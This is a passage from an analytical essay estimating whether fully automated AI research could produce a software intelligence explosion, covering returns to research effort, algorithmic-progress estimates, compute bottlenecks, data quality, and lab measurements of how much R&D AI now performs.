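But this $r$ counts compute as well as labour, and with a fixed stock of chips only labour grows after full automation. If labour is a third of research effort, the value to compare with 1 is a third of the measured $r$, or about 0.3, and progress slows down. The same correction would lower the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5. Among the software fields in the table, only SAT solvers would stay above 1.

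The size of the correction depends on how labour's share of research spending is calculated. OpenAI spent about \$700 million on salaries and \$1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes labour 41% of the total. Counting only research staff, but including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, lowers labour's share to about 25%. So the correction could divide $r$ by between 2.4 and 4. The correction also assumes that labour can make up for missing compute to a moderate degree, which is disputed.

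### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of $r$ for language models depend heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, which Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated in 2024. That estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and two co-authors estimated 3.5-fold a year for the whole training process. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, suggests the true figure could be tenfold or more. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put progress in pretraining at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

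The table below shows what each rate would mean if research effort triples every year. The last column gives how long ten doublings of efficiency would take after full automation, again assuming that $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one month.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | $r$ | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 98 years |
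| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 15 months |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 10 months |
| 3.5-fold | Whole training process | 1.1 | 8 months |
| 10-fold | Whole training process | 2.1 | 4.5 months |

In the first row, every doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, so the last few take decades. The middle three rows differ by only seven months. A forecast therefore depends much less on whether algorithms improve 2.5-fold or 3.5-fold a year than on the chance that one of the extreme estimates is right.

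The table still understates the effect of the yearly rate, because every row starts at the same speed. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year today, it takes more than 20 months to double, and if it grows tenfold a year, it takes less than four months. A company with faster algorithmic progress before automation should also reach its first doubling sooner after automation.

Even a single study leaves a wide range of possible values for $r$. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, but Forethought reports a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. With research effort tripling each year, $r$ could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5.

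Researchers disagree partly because they define progress differently. The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it over time. Progress looks faster at harder levels because an old algorithm might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match today's best models, if it could match them at all. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the measured pace can vary about tenfold between easy and hard levels.

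Researchers can avoid choosing a level by fitting a statistical model of how performance depends on compute, data and the year. This averages over many levels, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that it needs a lot of good data, which researchers rarely have, and assumes a formula for performance that is probably not exactly right. The choice of task also matters, because an innovation can greatly reduce the compute needed to pass a narrow benchmark while hardly helping on a broad one. Erdil and colleagues therefore doubt that one number can fully describe software progress.

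For image recognition, the estimate of $r$ can depend heavily on the choice of study. Forethought cites an OpenAI estimate that training efficiency doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, and an Epoch AI estimate that it doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Forethought's preferred $r$ of 1.4 uses the faster rate. If the slower rate were right and research effort had grown equally fast in both periods, simple division would give an $r$ of about 0.8.

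#### Selection bias

Most of these estimates come from models that companies chose to build, and that choice can bias the results. Researchers compare models from different years, estimate how much of the improvement comes from extra compute or data, and credit the rest to algorithms. If the companies with the most compute in a given year also have the best algorithms, researchers will mistake some of the benefit of those algorithms for a benefit of compute, and so underestimate how fast algorithms are improving. If the companies with less compute have the better algorithms, perhaps because they need them more, researchers will overestimate it.

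*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) suggests that observational estimates overstate algorithmic progress about ninefold, because they seem to undervalue the size of training datasets. Data mattered more in experiments where researchers kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of data, so selection could not affect the result. One might expect the opposite error, with estimated progress too slow, because firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms.

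That error applies to the growth rate, so if it also held for compute, an apparent threefold gain each year would really be a gain of 13%, and $r$ would fall from 1 to about 0.1. The note calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate, and it concerns data, so it would be a mistake to apply it to every number in the table. The error for compute could be much smaller or go in the other direction. But a ninefold error is larger than the differences between the published rates, and collecting more models of the same kind would not remove it.

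### What counts as research effort?

Research effort is also hard to measure. Ideally, researchers would choose the measure that best explains progress. Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure should at least explain progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect, but they often find that no available measure does.

Counts of published papers or authors leave out work that companies keep secret. They also miss ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, shortcuts between a network's layers that computer vision researchers made popular. Counting only papers on language leaves out the effort behind that idea, but adding all of computer vision includes much work that never helped a language model.

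This choice can change $r$ a lot, because a small new field usually grows faster than the wider one around it. Suppose efficiency triples every year, as does effort at the leading companies, while effort across all the research they draw on grows only 1.5-fold. Then $r$ is 1.0 by the narrow measure and 2.7 by the broad one. The narrow measure would be right if outside ideas rarely worked at the scale of the largest models, and the broad one if companies mostly refined what universities discovered. The right measure probably lies between the two, which would put $r$ above the estimates based on companies alone.

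Headcount is also a poor measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that company figures usually cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. New researchers may be less productive than earlier hires. If headcount triples in a year while average ability falls by a fifth, effort grows only 2.4-fold, and an $r$ of 1.0 calculated from headcount rises to about 1.3.

Measuring research effort by spending avoids some of these problems, since companies should pay more for people who contribute more. But a company that doubles its spending doesn't get twice the research if competition for staff has pushed up pay. Economists normally adjust for this with a price index. Cunningham and colleagues found no existing index suitable for AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

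Errors in measuring effort can bias the estimate of $r$ in either direction. Ideas from outside and declining staff quality both mean that effort grew more slowly than the figures suggest, so the true $r$ would be higher than the estimate. Leaving out compute has the opposite effect, because it attributes to researchers progress that more chips made possible.

### When AI joins the research

Dividing growth rates becomes less reliable once AI does a significant part of the work. Until recently, both rates seemed fairly steady. But Cunningham and colleagues suspect that effort now grows much faster than their threefold figure, because OpenAI has been quickly shifting research compute to AI coding. Their figure for efficiency dates from 2024, before most of this shift.

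A researcher can measure efficiency perfectly and still misestimate $r$. Suppose that the true $r$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.6, and both efficiency and effort have tripled every year for a long time. AI then makes effort grow ninefold a year. Progress speeds up gradually, so efficiency rises only about 4.2-fold in the first year. A researcher who counted all the new effort would calculate $r$ as $\ln 4.2 / \ln 9$, or about 0.65, and predict a slowdown. One who counted only people and chips, and missed AI's contribution, would get $\ln 4.2 / \ln 3$, or about 1.3, and predict an explosion.

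The measurement therefore gets worse just as it becomes more important. Correcting for the lag requires knowing $\lambda$, which the American data show is hard to estimate when effort and output rise together. A sudden change in the growth of effort could make $\lambda$ easier to estimate, because the two would stop rising together, but outsiders would need frequent data on both.

Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, AI labour and compute into one measure of effort, which assumes that AI researchers would face the same returns as people. They also mention that AI working alone on algorithms may run out of improvements quickly, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. The value of $r$ estimated from human history would be too high if AI finds the easy gains fast and then gets stuck where a person would try a different approach, and too low if new models have better ideas as well as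 working in larger numbers.

The size of the change is another problem. In Forethought's simulation, full automation multiplies research labour by 900, an increase that would take human labour more than six years at threefold growth a year. The research equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make almost any amount of progress in an afternoon. No real laboratory could do this, because some experiments need the results of earlier ones. Data from years of gradual hiring provide little evidence of how soon this dependence would limit progress.

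The value of $r$ may also change before full automation arrives, since it falls as software nears its limits. Forethought concludes that the sooner full automation comes, the more likely $r$ is to be above 1 at that point. An estimate from the past decade is therefore a better guide to an explosion in 2028 than to one in 2045.

Taken at face value, the evidence for language models allows an $r$ from about 0.4 to about 2, and dividing by three for fixed compute would put that whole range below 1. I would be overconfident if I concluded from these numbers either that $r$ is above 1 or that it is below 1.

 

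Better data could narrow the range, and much of it already exists inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Controlled experiments would deal with selection bias. A company could train models of several sizes on the same data, using both its 2023 methods and its current ones, and measure how much compute the new methods save. Monthly internal records of efficiency and effort would allow the kind of analysis that so far exists only for chess.

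None of this would settle whether AI faces the same returns as people. To test that, Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how much extra spending improves results on real training problems when AI agents, people, or both do the work. If the gains from AI agents shrink faster than the gains from people as budgets rise, forecasters should use a lower $r$ than the history of human research implies. Companies can run this comparison now, well before full automation.

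## How much does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Dividing $r$ by three to allow for a fixed stock of chips assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. It lowers $r$ too much if they can do so easily, and too little if they can hardly do so at all.

People who expect compute to hold back progress may be making any of three claims:

- Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute.
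- The tests have to be large, because small models are a poor guide to large ones.
- Some improvements help only models that use a lot of training compute.

Each of these could be true without the others. If researchers need many tests but small ones are enough, better algorithms ease the compute shortage by reducing the compute each test needs. If the tests have to grow with the largest models, better algorithms don't ease the shortage. And if the best improvements need scale, progress slows once training compute stops growing, even at a company that can run unlimited experiments.

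### How well can labour replace experiments?

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one research input can stand in for another. At $\sigma = 0$, research is like a recipe with fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra experiments are useless. Economists usually write research effort $E$ as

$$E = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

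where $K$ is experimental compute, $L$ is labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. At $\sigma = 1$ this becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table shows how much research effort grows if compute stays fixed, the two inputs have equal weight and labour multiplies.

| $\sigma$ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
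| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula simplifies to $1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)$. With compute ($K$) at 1 and labour ($L$) at 100, this gives $1/(0.5 + 0.005)$, or 1.98. The labour term is already so small that more labour would add almost nothing. At this elasticity, Forethought's 900-fold increase in research labour would slightly less than double research effort. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast, compared with Forethought's median estimate of 8 times.

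*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when the software loop becomes explosive at each elasticity. If $\sigma$ is above 1, $r$ has to exceed 1, as in the simplest model. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, $r$ times labour's weight has to exceed 1, which is where the division by three comes from. If $\sigma$ is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to get easier to find as they accumulate. A fixed number of human researchers could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

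These conditions are for growth without end, but the interval ends after a finite gain. At $\sigma = 0.9$, a company hits a ceiling only after its research effort has risen about 500-fold. The interval could therefore be short if $\sigma$ is slightly below 1, but probably not if it is 0.5, unless something else makes up for the missing compute.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies have divided their spending between researchers and compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should then spend a larger share of its budget on compute, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should spend a smaller share on it, because the same amount of compute costs less relative to pay.

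Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, pay from company accounts and job postings, and the price of compute from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. They then measured how the ratio of compute to staff changed as relative prices changed. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data, which would make labour a very good substitute for compute.

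They also tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as those models grow. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

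The same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves, pay stays the same, and the company quadruples its compute per researcher. Its use of compute rises much faster than the price falls, which gives an elasticity of 2. Now suppose the largest models also become four times as big. A full-size experiment then costs twice as much, but the company still runs the same number per researcher, so the elasticity is 0.

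The statistics slightly favour the version with large experiments. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed enormously. Both versions may still be wrong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, but they needed to observe how that number changed. Companies may also buy chips and hire people at the same time for reasons unrelated to prices, such as a large new investment. The study shows that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as an experiment, but there is little reason to be confident in either number.

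### Where the compute goes

The assumption of one third came from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Epoch AI counts any training that did not directly affect a released model as an experiment, so the two figures can both be right if most of what OpenAI classed as training never reached a product. A constant error in the ratio would not change Whitfill and Wu's elasticities, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

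OpenAI doesn't seem unusual. Epoch AI found similar proportions at Chinese companies in a March 2026 study, and other researchers found them for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented language models.

A company that spends 90% of its compute on experiments isn't necessarily short of compute. If a company spends its money well, the share of its research budget that goes to compute shows how much a little more compute would help today, but not what would happen with a hundred times the labour. In every row of the elasticity table, half of the research budget initially goes to compute, yet a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies effort by anywhere from 2 to 30. The 90% figure also leaves out salaries and doesn't distinguish a few enormous trial runs from thousands of small ones.

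Changes in the shares of spending on labour and compute would be more informative. AI is making research labour cheaper, so companies should spend a growing share of their budgets on experiments if labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, and a growing share on AI labour if they are easy to substitute. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding rose a hundredfold, which suggests that substitution is easy. This evidence is weak because the starting level is unknown and AI was replacing human programmers as well as experiments.

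### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment. Forethought gives the example of a future where a laptop can train a model the size of GPT-3, so every researcher with a laptop can run experiments at that size.

This could remove the bottleneck. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution is. The loop then accelerates if $r$ is above 1, without dividing it by three. The initial jump in labour at full automation would still be limited by a shortage of experiments, but later growth would not make that shortage worse.

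The argument fails if useful experiments have to be as large as the company's best models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve experiments and final training runs in the same proportion. A company with enough chips for nine full-size experiments still has enough for only nine after its algorithms improve, although each one now produces a smarter model. To run more, it would have to keep experimenting at the old level of capability and hope that the results carried over to smarter models. The argument also assumes that the cost of experiments falls as fast as the cost of running AI researchers. Experiments mostly involve training, and if their cost falls more slowly, they will eventually limit the rate of progress.

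OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute, which Forethought takes as a sign that AI researchers could often skip large experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-size run. That would be a large one-time gain, but it wouldn't help growth afterwards unless AI kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

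Forethought lists other ways in which plentiful AI labour could save compute. AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts, stop a run as soon as its result is clear and spend longer choosing which experiment to do. They could also concentrate on prompting or on the tools around a model, where experiments usually need little compute. Most of these savings have a limit. For example, if half of a company's experimental compute goes to runs with mistakes in them, eliminating every mistake can at most double the useful compute.

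The GPT-4 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI predicted how a single design would perform at a larger size. Research usually involves choosing between designs, and one design's advantage over another may grow, shrink or reverse as models get larger.

### Improvements that need scale

Such changes may account for most of the measured progress in language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain Epoch AI's estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, swapped out its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all those they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with a design from before 2017. Including other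 researchers' estimates for innovations they couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain was still less than a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the unexplained progress by training models of different sizes. The biggest change in the period was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended this trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which is less than the largest models used, and got a factor of 352.

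The other change that mattered more at scale was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. The old rule put too much into model size, and the amount of wasted compute grew with the budget. At 2023 scale, the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 3,360, and these two changes account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

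The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and frontier models are thousands of times bigger. Over such a long extrapolation, a small error in the LSTM trend would greatly change the factor of 352. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs at large sizes, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

The figures in Cunningham and colleagues' summary of this research, 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, are therefore rough. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360-fold works out to about 2.1-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, that rate would put $r$ near 0.7 before any correction for fixed compute.

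#### Progress without new ideas

If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise even when nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with exponentially more compute. Its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM using the same compute, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. It doesn't improve at all when the baseline is a standard transformer, because the modern one's advantage is a factor of two at every scale.

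If AI research were fully automated but the stock of chips stayed fixed, the gains from applying old discoveries at larger scales would stop. New discoveries would still deliver their full gains. If AI researchers found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, they could use it immediately at their existing scale. The result therefore implies that past efficiency growth overstates how much researchers discovered, but not that 88% of progress would disappear. The size of the overstatement depends on how much of the growth came from applying old discoveries at larger scales.

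Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, but quality above the level of compute has no effect. If compute is 10 and algorithmic quality is 5, capability is 50. Raising quality to 10 raises capability to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. An automated laboratory in this position could develop much better algorithms but not benefit from them until the company bought more chips.

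They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Companies had rapidly growing compute, so they looked for algorithms that suited large scale and had little reason to look for the best algorithm at a fixed budget. An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for it, and might find improvements that earlier researchers ignored.

This is plausible, but so is a less encouraging possibility that Forethought raises. Each increase in compute may have given researchers new easy improvements to find, because nobody had designed algorithms for that scale. With a fixed number of chips, they would eventually run out of them. Academic researchers have worked with limited compute for years, yet progress at small scale still seems to have been slower than at the frontier. That counts somewhat against the hopeful explanation, though many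 academics were probably looking for ideas that would work in larger models.

### How much of the progress is better data?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) that most of the progress usually credited to algorithms comes from better training data. If he is right, a forecast based on the supply of new algorithmic ideas may miss the main source of that progress.

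Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim directly. They trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public datasets from successive years between 2019 and 2025, then scored each model on a group of fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget they used, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Efficiency improved about 1.57-fold a year when both changed, close to the 1.5-fold figure for small models.

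The balance could be different in large models. Irrelevant text does more damage to small models, which have little room to store information, while filtering too strictly leaves large models short of training data. Patel and Han also note that new designs often allowed training to use more compute without breaking down, a benefit that doesn't count as efficiency at a fixed amount of compute.

Data could slow an automated laboratory in a way that adding AI researchers can't fix. Most of the datasets in the experiment were filtered from the same huge copy of the web, and filtering can improve them only so much. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering may be a one-time gain. They are more optimistic about data for later training stages, such as automatically marked practice problems, because AI could help produce it.

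AI may also be good at choosing data. Patel and Han quote Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that an automated researcher could train models on different selections and keep whichever works best. That would speed up progress on data, but each comparison needs a training run, so it would use more experimental compute.

Data from outside the laboratory is a harder case. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. The shortages matter most at the end of the interval, because superintelligence requires AI to surpass people even in fields that leave few records.

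### Waiting for results

Compute also affects how long researchers have to wait. Pretraining a leading model takes several months, which lengthens the generation time, and large experiments add shorter delays. Ten three-week experiments that have to run in sequence take about seven months.

Companies could use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, a company's run takes two months, and training efficiency then improves 30-fold. The company could use a threefold gain to finish the next run in 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to make the model stronger. Forethought expects companies to choose shorter runs when progress is fast, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Companies could also improve existing models through shorter training stages or better tools, without training a new model from scratch.

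A run that lasts a third as long on the same chips uses a third of the compute, so algorithms that work best at large scale lose some of their advantage. If improvements depend on scale, an automated laboratory would have to trade the benefits of scale against the faster learning that shorter runs allow. The delay is therefore likely to be longest if large experiments are necessary, which is also when extra labour helps least.

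### Experiments that could settle it

The cheapest test is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Cunningham and colleagues propose this as a substitute for costlier experiments. The survey could show how much weight each input deserves, but it would be a poor way to measure the elasticity of substitution. In the table above, doubling the labour multiplies effort by 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.5 at an elasticity of 2. No manager can estimate progress that precisely. The difference becomes obvious only when labour rises tenfold or more, which few managers have experienced.

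A company could instead randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. Randomisation matters because managers normally give the most chips to the projects they expect to succeed, which makes compute look more useful than it is. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and it would be difficult to give any team a hundred times its usual staff.

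Using AI labour solves that problem. A company could set AI agents to improve a training procedure and raise the number of agents from one to a hundred while holding the compute for experiments fixed. After allowing for duplicated work, an improvement twice as large would suggest an elasticity of substitution near 0.5, and one ten times as large would suggest an elasticity near 1. Repeating the test with different amounts of experimental compute would show whether running more experiments removed the limit on what extra agents could add.

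METR came closest to this in July 2026 with a study of agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about \$2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' budget covered both their own running costs and the chips for their experiments, so they probably ran out of ideas rather than compute. But the agents' results came from a single run, and METR did not vary labour and compute separately, so the study can't provide an elasticity.

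A test on a model as small as NanoGPT also can't show whether experiments have to be large. To find out, researchers would need to test many improvements discovered in small models at full size and see how many still work. Few organisations have enough compute to do this from scratch, but the leading companies do it whenever they prepare a new model. Their records of which gains carried over to full size, and how much of each gain remained, would be better evidence than anything now public.

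## How much of the labs' research work does AI do?

The more research labour AI supplies, the more it matters how well labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Published figures for AI's current share of that labour vary widely, even for a single company. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of new production code in May 2026, but the company rated AI as leading only 26% of its research and development work in August. These figures are compatible because code is only part of research, and leading a task takes more than writing its code.

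### Code, tasks, hours and money

AI's share of the code is the easiest thing to measure, since a company's software can record which lines came from an AI tool. Counting tasks covers more of the work, but someone has to list what the researchers do and judge how much of each task AI did, so the result depends on who does this and how they divide up the work. A company could also track its researchers' hours to see which activities they have stopped doing, or compare its spending on running AI researchers with its spending on salaries.

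These counts can differ a lot even when all of them are accurate. Suppose a company has 100 equally large tasks, and AI does 80 of them at \$100 each while people do the other 20 at \$1,000 each. AI then does 80% of the tasks but accounts for only 29% of the spending (\$8,000 of \$28,000). The share of tasks is the better guide to how much work people would have to take back without AI, while the three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses the share of spending.

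### Why automating 90% of tasks may only double the speed

Suppose a research project has ten tasks that a team must do in order. Nine of them take a day each. The tenth is to work out what the results mean and what to try next. AI then learns to do the first nine in almost no time, but people still have to do the tenth. The gain depends on how long that takes them:

| Length of the tenth task | Project before AI | Project after AI | Speed-up |
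|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 1 day | 10 times |
| 3 days | 12 days | 3 days | 4 times |
| 9 days | 18 days | 9 days | 2 times |

AI has automated 90% of the tasks in every row. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a fraction $p$ of the original working time and does that part $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

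In the last row $p$ is one half, so even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed.

The law also implies that automating the last task could matter more than automating all the others. If AI does the tasks it can automate 100 times as fast as people, then in the last row, automating nine of the ten tasks cuts the project from 18 days to about 9. Automating the tenth as well cuts it to just over four hours. A company could therefore report 90% automation for years with modest gains, then speed up abruptly if it had enough compute for its experiments.

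Real companies have some ways around the limit. People freed from nine tasks can all work on the tenth, and a team can run many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some of his colleagues dispute, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the total output of code only so far. For example, if engineers spent half their time on other work, their code output could at most double. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If other work were a strict bottleneck, it could have taken at most an eighth of their time in 2024.

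More likely, either AI sped up some of the other work too, or engineers now write more code for each useful result. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's post describes the second possibility, in which teams test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

### Who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most carefully defined figure for AI-written code: the share of lines merged into the company's production codebase that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. By May 2026 it was over 80%.

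Anthropic thinks its 80% figure is an underestimate, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include automatically generated files. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) cites Google's report that AI generates 50% of its new code. Without a shared definition of new code, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 50% and 80% reflects a real difference in AI use.

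A high share of code written by AI is also weaker evidence of automated research than it seems. Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip, have written almost all machine code for decades, and people moved on to higher-level work. Toner and colleagues report that some observers likewise regard AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The comparison fails to the extent that AI also takes over the higher-level work, and counting lines of code doesn't measure how much of that work AI does.

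Some of the code would not exist without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. Suppose a team does 100 tasks by hand and AI then adds 300 clean-up tasks that people would have skipped. AI's share of the tasks rises from zero to 75%, even though the people do the same work as before. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does.

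The share of coding done by AI is a somewhat useful indicator, not a "relatively useless" one, because a company that can hand over almost all its coding has removed one possible bottleneck. But once the share passes 80%, it can't rise much more, so further progress has to show up in other measures.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic introduced a broader measure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. To measure AI's share of research and development, Anthropic built a prototype R&D Automation Index using Epoch AI's scale of automation levels.

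Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI has no part in a task. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI can do large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), AI can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution with no human involvement. Anthropic rated its work from internal records, including Slack messages.

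Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

The jump from 1% to 26% could exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If many tasks were just below the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement could have moved them across it. The boundary is also a matter of judgement, since it depends on when close direction becomes supervision. A researcher who gets used to writing shorter instructions could move a task from AL3 to AL4 without any change in the model.

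Another weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the problems that the company acknowledges. The trend would still be usable if the raters were consistently too generous, but if each new version was more generous than the last, the ratings would rise even if AI's share of the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the February and August records without knowing the dates.

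Even if the ratings are accurate, it is hard to extrapolate from only two readings. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly until few cases are left. Fitting such a curve to the two readings, 1% and 26%, puts the share at 90% by about February 2027. Research would not be fully automated at either date, because a person still supervises every task at AL4. The remaining tasks may also be harder than the ones AI took over first, in which case both dates are too early.

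### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its milestone of building an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next milestone is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

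This milestone can't be compared directly with Anthropic's index, because OpenAI's claim is about what its system can do, while Anthropic's figure is about how much of the company's work Claude actually does. OpenAI could have a capable intern and rarely use it. How often the intern needs help also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours. A task that needs one intervention may still save most of a day, but someone has to be available and notice the problem.

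OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold, which is better evidence that its researchers rely on AI. Coding inference can't exceed 100% of research compute, so its share must have started at 1% or less. The share would now be 1% if it started at 0.01%, but 30% if it started at 0.3%, which would make AI labour one of the main costs of OpenAI's research.

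Growing 100-fold in six months means doubling about every 27 days. At that rate, the share would go from 1% to all research compute in another six months, leaving nothing for experiments, so growth has to slow. The level at which it slows will be more informative than the growth so far. If the share levels off at 5%, that would suggest that OpenAI gets more from its chips by running experiments, or that its models need little compute to run. If it keeps rising past 30%, that would mean the company values additional AI labour highly enough to give up experiments for it.

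### Can AI choose what to work on?

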